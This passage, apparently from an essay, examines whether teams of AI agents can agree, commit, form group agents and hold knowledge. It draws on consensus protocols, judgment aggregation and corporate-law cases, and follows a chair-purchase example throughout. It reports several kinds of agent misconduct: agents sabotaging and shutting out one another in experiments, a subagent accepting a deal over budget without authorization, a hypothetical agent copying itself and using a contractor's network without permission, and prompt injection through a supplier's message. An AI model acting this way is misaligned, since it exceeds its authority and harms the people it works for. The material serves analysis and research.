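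AI agents can easily end up in the inmates' position. A developer could tell each of 30 agents that it belongs to a team but never connect them. Every agent might still write "we", and their outputs might fit together perfectly.

### Why an orchestrator can't promise for a subagent

The computer scientist Mark Burgess developed promise theory for systems of independent parts. *When Machines Make Promises They Don't Mean* explains that, in this theory, an agent can promise only its own behaviour. An orchestrator's instruction is an attempt to bring about cooperation, and whether it succeeds depends on what the subagent commits to in return. Full cooperation takes two promises, one to provide something and another to accept it.

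Suppose the orchestrator tells the manager that the purchasing subagent will order the chairs on Friday. If the purchasing subagent has said nothing, the orchestrator is predicting what it will do. The prediction may be good, because AI companies train their models to follow instructions, but the subagent may lack the ordering tool or may never have received the instruction. The manager has more to rely on if the purchasing subagent says that it will place the order on Friday once it has the final price, especially if the negotiating subagent has promised to send that price.

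This comes close to Gilbert's case of a leader who decides for everyone, because in both cases the subagents must contribute something themselves. But Gilbert would not count the two subagents' promises as a joint commitment, because each agent would have bound itself separately.

Engineers have a practical reason to define agreement without mentioning intentions. FIPA ACL, a 1996 language for messages between software agents, defined each message partly by the sender's beliefs and intentions. *When Machines Make Promises They Don't Mean* attributes the language's failure to the lack of a reliable way to check those beliefs and intentions. Computer scientists who work on consensus avoid this problem by looking only at what each machine proposes and decides.

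### What consensus means in computing

A bank may keep the same account on several computers so that it survives if one breaks down. The computers then have to settle on the same record even if messages arrive late or a machine fails. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, give the three standard requirements, in which a "correct" process is one that isn't faulty:

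- Validity: a correct process decides only on a value that some correct process proposed.
- Agreement: no two correct processes decide on different values.
- Termination: every correct process eventually decides.

The number of participants needed to reach agreement depends on how they can fail. If a faulty machine only falls silent, three participants are enough to tolerate one failure. A Byzantine machine, which can fail in arbitrary ways, can also send different messages to different machines. Xu and Ounis (2026) state the classical result in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that tolerating f Byzantine machines takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so tolerating one takes at least four.

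Suppose the chair team's four agents are voting on the $32,000 offer, and the negotiating subagent is following instructions hidden in one of the supplier's messages. This faulty agent might never vote, so the others can't wait for four votes. They decide once an answer has three. Any two groups of three drawn from four agents share at least two members (3 + 3 − 4 = 2). Only one agent is faulty, so at least one shared member is honest and votes only once. "Accept" and "reject" therefore can't both get three votes.

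With three agents and no orchestrator, the honest agents can wait for only two votes, and two groups of two may share just one member. If that member is the faulty negotiating subagent, it can send "accept" to the budget subagent, which favours accepting, and "reject" to the purchasing subagent, which favours rejecting. Each honest agent then counts two matching votes, and they reach opposite decisions. In general, if f agents are faulty, agents need 2f + 1 matching votes. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, so at least one shared member is honest. If the honest agents are split, neither answer may get enough votes, so full protocols add more rounds.

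A decision reached this way partly resembles a joint commitment, because it depends on the other agents' votes and no correct agent goes back on it alone. But an agent that broke the protocol would only count as faulty, and the three requirements don't give the others standing to complain. Four honest agents could also satisfy all three requirements while accepting an offer over the manager's limit.

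The 3f + 1 rule also helps only if the designer has a realistic figure for f. Machines in separate buildings rarely break down together, but Anthropic found that copies of one model tend to make the same bad decision in the same situation. A hidden instruction that fools one subagent may therefore fool all four.

### When agents can revise their answers

Classical protocols such as Paxos and Raft assume deterministic machines, which always respond to the same input in the same way, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The protocols also treat a value as permanent once a majority has accepted it, while agents that discuss a problem are supposed to change their answers when they read a better argument.

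In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents work on a mathematical problem. Two answer 17 and one answers 13, so a majority vote at that point would choose 17. After the agents read one another's reasoning, one of the two that answered 17 switches to 13, the correct answer, which then has the majority.

Ruan and colleagues therefore change the three standard requirements. They keep a form of termination, under which some correct agent must eventually produce an answer. Their version of validity requires any output to be at least as good as the best answer that some majority of the agents produced individually. They drop the requirement that all agents decide on the same thing. The system may give different answers over time, provided that later ones are no worse.

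In the Aegean protocol, a leader collects the agents' answers and reasoning, sends them all to every agent and asks for revised answers. It stops when enough agents have given the same answer for enough rounds in a row, normally two out of three agents for two rounds. On a set of school mathematics problems, stopping at the first majority gave 85% accuracy, while waiting until the majority held for a second round gave about 98%. Waiting longer than that didn't help. On olympiad problems, five small models did about as well when three answers had to match as when all five did. Aegean was between 1.2 and 20 times faster than systems that wait for every agent, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of theirs.

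The proofs behind Aegean assume that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. To test this, Ruan and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, exchange answers with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Llama's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 3% to 54.4%. But DeepSeek had solved 70% of the problems before the exchange, so Llama sometimes saw a correct solution and still answered incorrectly. The assumption holds only roughly, and so do the guarantees that depend on it. Aegean also allows only for agents that stop responding, not for ones that mislead the others.

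A majority that lasts two rounds is better evidence that the agents have settled on an answer than a majority that lasts only one, but it doesn't show that they are committed to it. Two agents may both stay with 13 because each has worked it out correctly, and either might still change its answer if the leader asked a third time.

### When the same word covers different reasons

Mathematical answers are easier to compare than answers in ordinary language. In the chair purchase, one agent might write "accept, subject to the service terms" and another "yes to the chairs". A classical protocol compares values character by character, so it would treat these two acceptances as a disagreement. If the agents could answer only "accept" or "reject", their votes would match even if one meant the chairs alone and the other meant the whole offer.

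Xu and Ounis tried to certify that agents agree in meaning as well as in their verdicts. In their tests, ten agents, two of which could be faulty, judged whether the available evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. If at least five agents gave the same verdict for similar reasons, the protocol certified both the verdict and a numerical summary of the reasoning. If the verdicts matched well enough but the reasons didn't, it certified only the verdict. Otherwise it aborted.

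The check on reasons did not make the verdicts safer. Xu and Ounis proved that, for the same level of guarantee, the check could not certify more decisions than a majority vote backed by the same number of signatures. In their tests, the two methods certified the same tasks.

It was also hard to measure whether reasons were similar. The protocol first used software that gives each text a direction in an abstract space, with similar directions for similar meanings, and accepted reasons within about 37 degrees of a common centre. But honest agents explain the same verdict in very different ways, and a tenth of them were more than 57 degrees from the centre of their group. Some attackers kept the honest verdict and corrupted only the reasoning, and 90% of the attacks designed to escape notice fell within the accepted range. Requiring a stricter answer format reduced the spread among honest agents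 about twentyfold without bringing the attacks any closer. For the chairs, this is another reason to prefer an "accept offer" tool with fixed fields to a free-text "accept".

Xu and Ounis also found a flaw in their own protocol. In one test, five honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. The two faulty agents voted with the three, which made a five-five tie, and the protocol's tie-break rule favoured "support". The protocol then issued a valid certificate for the verdict that only a minority of the honest agents had reached. This happened even though the test had ten agents and the 3f + 1 rule requires only seven to tolerate two faulty ones. Adding four lines of code that require the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote removed the problem.

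### Truces between agents with incompatible tasks

Agents that start out in conflict and end up with one plan are better evidence of agreement than agents whose answers happen to match, because a shared habit is less likely to explain the result. In Anthropic's experiment with the server software, for example, three agents were told to use different programming languages and sabotaged one another's work. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

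Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution, by standing down or otherwise. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled.

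The 98% for Mythos 5 includes some runs in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, because these also counted as truces. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often shut the other agents out before resolving the conflict.

In many successful runs, the agents left written messages apologising, explaining that their instructions conflicted and arranging a truce. They then undid their interference and asked for a human to step in. This may count as an agreement on Gilbert's account, because each agent openly expressed readiness to stop and the others could read it. But the account also requires that an agent that resumed interfering would be answerable to the others for breaking the truce. The apologies are only weak evidence of this, because they concerned what the agents had done before the truce.

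Bratman's conditions fit a truce well in one respect, because each side normally stops only if the others do. They also distinguish a truce from a settlement by force, in which one agent shuts the others out and gets its way regardless of what they intend, like the traveller who puts a companion in the trunk.

But some of the stand-downs may have involved less agreement than the word "truce" implies. The three agents were copies of one model, and each might have concluded independently that it should stop and ask a human. Their decisions would then match for the same reason that the branch names did, and the agents would only be announcing in their messages what each was going to do anyway. Under promise theory, this could still count as three promises, each about the agent's own behaviour, but Gilbert and Bratman would both require the agents' decisions to depend on one another.

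Coincidence is a much weaker explanation for the contests that some Mythos 5 agents held. One agent had to propose a test, the others had to accept it, and the losers had to respond to a result that no agent could have been sure of beforehand. Gilbert's account can explain why the losers gave up their own users' goals, because a joint commitment can give people a reason to act against their personal goals. Or the losers may simply have been inclined to give way after losing.

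The agents had mixed motives. In one run, the agent working in the language Rust proposed an objective contest partly because it expected to win. In its written reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against being seen to shop for a favourable measure. Bratman allows the parties to a shared intention to have different reasons, so mixed motives don't rule one out. Gilbert also allows an agent to be jointly committed to a contest while privately hoping to gain from it.

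Searle's account is the hardest to test a truce against. The agents' messages and reasoning could show that each treated stopping as something "we" were doing, but on his view of the mind, that evidence couldn't show that any of the agents intended it.

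## Can the system intend or know something that no single agent does?

Gilbert, Bratman and Searle explain joint action through what the individual members intend or owe one another. But people also say that an organisation intends or knows something when some or all of its members do not. A newspaper may report that a company intends to close a factory even though three of its seven directors voted against it, or that the company knew of a fault that no single manager fully understood. The office manager might likewise say of the chair purchase that the team decided to accept although the budget subagent objected, or that the team knew the deal was over the limit although the agent that wrote "Agreed" did not.

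### How separate acts become a company's decision

The philosopher Peter French defended this way of talking in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He argued that a company has an internal decision structure made up of an organisation chart of posts and ranks and a set of rules by which people can recognise a decision as the company's own, such as a rule that the board decides by majority vote. According to the summary in Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), this structure subordinates and combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision.

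French gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to join a uranium cartel. Junior staff prepare reports, and three executives read them and vote to join. Each executive may have a private reason, such as pleasing a superior, but the vote follows the company's rules, and joining fits its established policy. French concludes that the event can also be correctly described as the company joining the cartel for profit, even if no executive voted for that reason.

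A team of AI agents usually has the chart, because the developer decides which agent assigns work to which, but it often lacks the rules. In the chair purchase, no rule settles whether the team accepts an offer when the negotiating subagent writes "Agreed", when the budget subagent clears the price, or only when the purchasing subagent places the order. The negotiating subagent wrote "Agreed", the budget subagent objected, and the purchasing subagent did nothing. On French's account, without such a rule, these events can't also be described as something the team did.

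### What a group agent needs

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed the best-known current theory of group agents, also require the group to form its own judgments and act on them coherently. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that any intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three conditions.

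List thinks that some groups meet them too. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if nobody can explain a group's behaviour without treating the group as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one, just as physicists' need for gravity in their explanations is a reason to believe in gravity. Pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but whose behaviour can be explained as that of many separate agents.

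The members of a group agent can disagree, so the budget subagent's objection doesn't by itself stop the chair team from being one. But a single set of beliefs and goals explains the team's behaviour badly. An agent that wanted to spend at most $30,000 and believed that the offer came to $32,000 would have declined or asked the manager. This team wrote "Agreed" and then ordered nothing. Anyone trying to predict its behaviour would do better to find out which agent had read which message. A team would be much easier to treat as one agent if its members all checked one shared record of the price, the limit and the state of the order before acting.

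### The discursive dilemma

Even a team with a shared record and a clear voting rule can contradict itself. Suppose the company has three agents review each offer, and the team should accept an offer if and only if the price and the delivery date are both acceptable.

| | Is the price acceptable? | Is the delivery date acceptable? | Should we accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
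| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer has applied the rule correctly. But if the team adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the price and delivery date are both fine and that it should turn down the offer, even though price and delivery are the only tests.

Lawyers noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges split on those two questions the same way the reviewers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces problems with a similar structure to the mathematician Poisson in 1837. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the pattern the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that tries to give reasons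 for its decisions.

The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can decide without contradicting itself. A team of agents that approved the price on Monday and the delivery date on Tuesday would face the same constraint when it had to decide on the whole offer on Wednesday.

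### Why no voting rule avoids it

List and Pettit asked whether a better rule than majority voting would solve the problem. They proved that no rule does if it meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of judgments, provided each member's own judgments are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments, so nobody's count for more.
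- Systematicity: the group's judgment on each question depends only on the members' judgments on that question, and depends on them in the same way for every question.

No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete (it takes a view on every question), consistent (it never accepts both a statement and its denial) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The result applies to any group of two or more members that judges at least two independent statements, the statement that both are true, and the denial that both are true.

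The three reviewers show why. Two of them support "the price is acceptable", two support "the delivery date is acceptable", and two support "the offer fails at least one of the tests". Under anonymity and systematicity, statements with equal support must get equal treatment. If the team accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their denials, which also contradict each other: the price is unacceptable, the delivery date is unacceptable, and the offer passes both tests. The argument holds whatever share of the votes a statement needs, so changing the threshold doesn't help.

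A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and List does not require anonymity and weakens the systematicity requirement. The group's judgment on each question must still depend only on the members' judgments on that question, and the group must accept whatever all its members accept. When questions are connected as the reviewers' are, the only rules that meet these conditions and give complete and consistent judgments in every case are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular member's judgments.

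### What the usual procedures give up

One solution is to have the reviewers vote only on price and delivery, and have software derive the decision on the offer from those votes. Under this premise-based procedure, the team accepts the offer even though two of its three reviewers favor rejecting it. The procedure gives up systematicity because the reviewers' opinions on the offer itself don't count.

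A group that votes on premises can reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. In a workplace example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a separate majority vote on each one commits the group to the sacrifice.

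In a conclusion-based procedure, the reviewers vote only on whether to accept the offer. It fails by two votes to one, as most reviewers want, but the team has no collective reason for rejecting it. If the supplier asked whether to lower the price or deliver sooner, the team couldn't answer from its votes, because most reviewers find the price acceptable and most find the delivery date acceptable.

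A group can stay consistent by deciding the questions one at a time and letting earlier answers limit later ones, but the outcome can then depend on the order. If the reviewers decide on price and delivery first, the team has to accept the offer. If they decide on the offer first and then the price, the team rejects the offer, approves the price and has to conclude that the delivery date is unacceptable, although two of the three think it is fine. In an agent team, the developer or the orchestrator normally sets the order and can therefore decide the result.

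A group can also require very wide support before taking a view. With three connected questions, requiring more than two-thirds support prevents contradictions. Three reviewers would then have to be unanimous. Here they disagree on all three questions, so the team would have no view on the price, the delivery date or the offer. List and Pettit warn that a group run this way would usually be unable to get anything done.

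Discussion sometimes removes the problem. Majority votes are consistent if an odd number of members can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The group's judgments then match the middle member's. Reviewers A, B and C can't be arranged this way. Copies of one model with the same information might rarely face the dilemma, since they tend to judge alike, but then three reviewers would add little to what one provides.

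### Group agents and AI

For List, the discursive dilemma shows why a group's judgments may not simply repeat its members'. To be coherent, a group has to let its judgment on one question depend on its judgments on others, and sometimes has to overrule most of its members. He has suggested that companies are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. Both kinds of system combine inputs from many sources, update their beliefs, and have to be rational as a whole to function well.

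List also points out a limit to the comparison between companies and AI systems. A company consists of people and can't act unless some of them act. People design an AI system and switch it on, but it may then run with little human involvement. A team of AI agents has features of both. Its members are electronic, but they are joined by roles, reports and votes, the kind of arrangement List calls social. He notes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems usually ask how the agents interact, and seldom whether the whole system is an agent.

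### The charge of fiction

Several philosophers think that "group agent" is only a useful way of speaking. Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie calls the strongest, argues that actions always originate in a company's members and that the company merely carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. In his view, people literally have intentions in their conscious minds, while a company has only "as if" intentions, either because it resembles a person or because the law treats it as one.

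Applied to a company, this objection contrasts a group that has only as-if intentions with members who have real ones. If AI subagents also have only as-if intentions, the objection is no reason to describe the subagents as agents but not the team.

*Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) asks whether group agency is real or just a fiction, and challenges List and Pettit's realism. In another paper, Moen argues that treating groups as agents does not help to predict what they do, because List and Pettit underestimate how members act strategically towards one another. Among the three reviewers, for example, Reviewer B objects only to the delivery date. If B knows that the team uses a premise-based procedure, it can get the offer rejected by falsely reporting that the price is unacceptable too, which creates a majority against the price. An observer who knew the procedure and every reviewer's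 honest opinion would then wrongly predict that the team would accept the offer.

How far this applies to AI agents depends on whether they care about the team's decision or only about their own part of the job. A subagent that only checks delivery dates has little reason to misreport a price. But strategic behaviour is possible. In Anthropic's experiment on rewriting server software, an agent proposed a contest partly because it expected to win.

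### Speaking through a proxy

Kirk Ludwig rejects group agents because of how sentences about groups work. "We built a boat" can mean that each of us built one, or that one boat was built and each of us, and nobody else, had a part in building it. Neither meaning requires a group agent in addition to the individuals. Ludwig extends this analysis to institutions in *The Ontology of Collective Action*. In 1954, the US Supreme Court reversed a ruling it had made in 1896, when all its judges were different people. On Ludwig's account, "the Supreme Court" works as a description that can refer to different judges at different times, and those judges are the only agents involved.

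Spokespersons are a difficulty for this view. If a union's spokesperson announces a strike, the union has announced it, even though the other members said nothing. In "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014), Ludwig answers that the members have together accepted an arrangement in which what this person says in this role counts as the group's announcement. They contribute to the announcement by creating and maintaining the role, so every agent involved is still an individual.

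On that account, the negotiating subagent could speak for the team only if the other agents had accepted it in that role. In the chair purchase, they had no say in that choice, since the developer gave the subagent the messaging tool and the orchestrator gave it the task. If it was a proxy for anyone, it was more plausibly for the people who set up the system than for the other subagents.

Pettit's "Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions" (2014) replies to such critics by rejecting the three forms of the charge listed in its title: that talk of group agents is a metaphor, that the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, and that theories of society can do without group agents. The workplace vote makes the second hard to defend, because when a premise-based procedure commits the group to a sacrifice that all its members oppose, no individual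 holds the judgment on which the group acts. Ludwig could respond that the members still choose to follow the procedure, and that only the members perform any acts. Both can be right, since Ludwig is describing who performs the acts and Pettit is describing whose judgments the acts follow. The judgments matter more to the office manager, who wants to know what the team will do next.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. Pettit holds that a collection of people becomes a group agent when it undertakes to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how it could undertake anything unless it was already an agent. The puzzle is less pressing for AI agents, because a developer can impose a decision procedure on them before they start work.

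### When the orchestrator overrules the others

In many agent teams, the subagents report to the orchestrator, which decides without a vote. If reviewers B and C advise against an offer and the orchestrator accepts it, someone could say either that the team accepted it over two objections or that the orchestrator accepted it after consulting three tools.

An orchestrator whose judgment always prevails is a dictator in the sense of the theorem. The team's judgments are simply the orchestrator's, so they are equally coherent. Thomas Hobbes thought of all organised groups this way, as crowds that become one person by authorizing somebody to speak for them. Pettit calls this position redundant realism, because it holds that the group agent exists but that mentioning it adds nothing to what we know about its spokesperson. It is simpler to describe such a team as one agent with tools. The subagents'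 reports may influence the decision, but that doesn't distinguish them from tools, since a calculator's results can influence a decision too.

List and Pettit also describe a weaker kind of authority, who steps in only when the members' votes conflict and whose decisions the members can appeal. They think company directors implicitly have a similar role. If an orchestrator could overrule the reviewers only to remove a contradiction, most of the team's judgments would come from the voting procedure. The same would be true of spending decisions if the budget subagent had a veto the orchestrator couldn't lift. In either case, no agent's opinion would automatically be the team's, and there would be some reason to call the team a group agent.

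The chair team fits neither description. No rule gave the budget subagent's objection more weight than advice, so the team had no collective procedure. The orchestrator was not in full control either, because the negotiating subagent wrote "Agreed" to the supplier without first getting the orchestrator's decision.

### Adding up what employees know

Knowledge might seem easier to attribute to a group than intention, because one could add up what the members know. An American court approved that method in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the bank didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within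 the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both.

The jury convicted, and the First Circuit upheld the instruction. The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what its employees know about it. This combined knowledge did not establish guilt on its own. The jury also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully, which the judge said it could infer from flagrant indifference across the organisation.

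Other courts have refused to build a guilty state of mind in this way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected an instruction that would have let a jury find that a contractor knowingly made false claims even if no single employee knew they were false. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America*, decided the same year, a nursing home resident died after leaving the building in her wheelchair and falling down the outside steps. She was supposed to wear an alarm bracelet, but the order for it no longer appeared on her treatment sheet. The highest court in Massachusetts held that prosecutors could not combine the conduct and knowledge of several employees, none of them reckless, to prove the company guilty of manslaughter.

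The English Court of Appeal took a similar view of fraud in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952). An agent selling a bungalow praised it to the buyer without knowing about its structural problems. The owner knew about the problems but not about what the agent had said. The court would not combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statements to find fraud.

The same situation can easily arise in a team of agents. Suppose the negotiating subagent tells the supplier that the price is within budget, while the budget subagent has recorded that it isn't. If two employees had done this, courts that follow *Armstrong* would not find that the company had lied, although it might still be liable for carelessness.

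Computer scientists use the term "distributed knowledge" for whatever follows from the combined knowledge of a group's members, even if no member has worked it out. If the negotiating subagent knew only that the deal came to $32,000, and the budget subagent knew only that the limit was $30,000, the team would have distributed knowledge that the deal was over the limit, though neither agent would know it. In the actual chair purchase, the budget subagent had both figures and objected, so there is no need to combine what different agents knew. The question is whether the company knew what this one subagent had registered.

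### Whose knowledge counts

Courts ask a similar question about employees, and the leading answer comes from *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council. Two investment managers at Meridian used its funds to buy a large stake in a listed company. The law required anyone holding such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew of it. Meridian's board knew nothing about the purchase, and the company didn't disclose it.

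Lord Hoffmann held that Meridian knew. In his analysis, there is no company apart from the rules that determine which people's acts and states of mind count as the company's. If a statute doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, the court must infer this from the statute's purpose. This law was meant to reveal quickly who was buying into listed companies. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid disclosure by not supervising its investment managers. The knowledge of the manager who made the purchase therefore counted as Meridian's.

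Under this approach, the budget subagent's objection can count as the company's knowledge for one purpose and not another. The rule that ratification requires knowledge of the important facts protects the company from approving something in ignorance. If the manager replies "great" to the orchestrator's incomplete report, treating the manager as knowing what only the subagent had registered would defeat that purpose. A rule that requires a business to correct a misunderstanding it knows about, by contrast, protects the other side. A court applying that rule would have more reason to count what the company's monitoring software had recorded, since a company could otherwise remain ignorant by never reading its logs. However, the court in *Meridian* was choosing which human being's knowledge counted as the company's, so a later court would have to extend the decision to cover software.

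In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a contract made entirely by programs. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. An error by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's program was designed to quote 10 bitcoin for one ether when it lacked enough data. The exchange automatically closed other customers' positions at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

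Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it. A program can't know that someone is mistaken, so the court had to decide whose mind to examine. The majority chose the programmer's, from the writing of the program until the trades took place. The programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2, without knowing that it would only ever apply to buyers who were mistaken, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone wrong, and he thought such a trader would have.

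The majority's method suits programs that always do what their programmers specified. The trial judge had acknowledged that the law might need to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. Language models don't work from a fixed price rule. The people who trained the chair team's model had never heard of the supplier, and the manager who wrote the instructions didn't know what the offer would be. Under the majority's test, the budget subagent's objection probably wouldn't count, because neither the developer nor the manager had read it.

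The difference would matter if the supplier had made the mistake. Suppose it had typed $2,800 instead of $28,000, and the budget subagent had noted the obvious error before the negotiating subagent wrote "Agreed". A court that looked at what the developer knew would find no knowledge of the mistake. Under Lord Mance's test, the company could not keep the bargain, because any buyer who saw the price would have recognised the mistake. The subagent's note wouldn't be necessary for that result, but it would be useful evidence of how obvious the error was.

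### Four agents with different facts

Apart from the legal question, an engineer needs to know whether a team will use what its members have separately learned. Anthropic tested this in its experiment with groups of four agents. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the decisive facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

The facts weren't hard to interpret, since a single agent that had them all almost always chose correctly. Yet over 400 discussions per model, only groups running on Claude Mythos 5 usually did so. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17 to 36% of the time. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and four agents voting at random would have produced a majority for the right option in 5 cases out of 16, or 31%, because a two-two split isn't a majority. Most of the models did about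 as well as random voting, or worse, even after discussion.

Research on human groups has found the same pattern. Members tend to discuss what everybody already knows. A member may never mention a fact that only they hold, or may mention it but drop it once the others seem to agree with each other. Both can happen in an agent team. The budget subagent did mention its fact, but an orchestrator that reads two favourable reports and one objection may treat the objection as an outlier.

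Treating a team's knowledge as the sum of what its members know plainly misdescribes what guided the votes in this experiment. By that rule, every group knew enough to choose correctly, but with most of the models a large majority of groups failed to do so. The rule makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility. A company that splits a job among agents chooses what each one will see, and it can often give one of them all the facts. That makes it fair to hold the company to what its agents had jointly registered when it has a duty to report or keep records, but it is weak grounds for finding that the company lied.

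Adding up the agents' findings works when the findings don't depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, with a separate agent to judge whether each reported flaw was new and real. Agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266. Each flaw is useful to know about even if no agent has read about the others. The chair purchase is more like the hidden profile, because the price, the limit and the manager's wish to be asked about service contracts have to be considered together in one decision.

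Telling the orchestrator to give more weight to lone objections would only partly solve the problem. In a related test, one agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent didn't know that any scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Trusting lone reports more readily makes an agent better at handling hidden profiles but worse at handling liars. The budget subagent's objection is easier to handle because the orchestrator can check it by adding $28,000 and $4,000 and comparing the total with the manager's limit.

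## Who is the party: the running copy, the model or the whole system?

The chair team could finish its work within an hour, but a promise it makes may have to last much longer. Suppose the manager settles for the chairs alone at $28,000 and lets the negotiating subagent add a promise: "We will buy another 50 chairs in six months, at $140 each." That is $7,000 in sales for the supplier. By the time the purchase is due, the copy that wrote the promise will have stopped running. The developer may have moved the team to a newer model, cleared its memory or started a second team from the same files. It is then unclear whom "we" referred to.

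### Five candidates

The running copy is the obvious candidate because it wrote the words, but it usually lasts only as long as its task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with cheaper agents built on other models. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved the connection.

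The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, last longer than a running copy. But the model's developer fixed them before the supplier made any offer, so they contain nothing about the 50 chairs. Every other customer of the model uses the same weights, so if the weights had made the promise, a copy helping a student with homework would be as much the promisor as the chair team. If the supplier's agent ran on the same model, the promisor would be on both sides of the deal.

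A persona is the character a model displays, such as a courteous and careful negotiator. It can outlast the model if developers get the next model to behave the same way. A reliable character gives the supplier some reason to expect the team to keep its promises, but a new copy can't learn from that character what the promises are.

The configured team consists of the models and their instructions, roles, tools and stored records. It can carry the promise from one copy to the next because a later copy can read the entry an earlier one left. The last of the five is the human owner, here the company, which is legally the most likely of them to owe the supplier anything.

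| Who promised | If the copy ends | If the model is replaced | If the memory is erased | If the team is duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running copy | The promisor is gone | Doubtful, even if the conversation continues on the new model | It knows only what is still in its context window | Two copies have an equal claim to be the promisor |
| The weights | No change | The promisor is out of service, though perhaps archived | No change, since they never held the promise | Both teams run on the same promisor |
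| The persona | No change | It survives if the new model behaves alike | The character remains without the promise | Two teams share one character |
| The configured team | A new copy can read the record | The record survives, but the team may act on it differently | The team loses the promise | Two teams hold the same record |
| The company | It still owes | It still owes | It still owes, and the supplier's copy of the message can prove it | It owes 50 chairs' worth of business once |

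### Many copies as one individual

Counting copies of a model separately may be a mistake if they behave as a unit. The copies share weights roughly as the trunks of Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, share genes. Pando looks like a forest of about 47,000 trees, but the trunks are genetically identical and grow from a single root system. Each trunk seems to be an individual because felling it leaves the others standing, but the shared roots are a good reason to call the whole grove one organism.

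Such copies might coordinate without exchanging messages. A copy that knows others are running on the same weights can reason that, in the same situation, they will probably reach the same conclusion. Its choice is then evidence of theirs, and it can choose as if deciding for all of them. This reasoning involves more than the matching branch names in Anthropic's experiment, which came from a shared habit.

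But keeping a promise often requires copies to do different things. If the company has duplicated the chair team, exactly one of the two teams should order the 50 chairs. Two teams that reason identically will both order or both leave it to the other. If each tosses a coin, exactly one of them orders only half the time (2 × ½ × ½). They need something to distinguish them, such as a number, or a shared record in which the first team to order marks the promise as kept. Thousands of other copies of the model work for other customers and have never read the promise. The supplier has no claim on them, even if they would all have made the same promise.

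### Thin and thick identity

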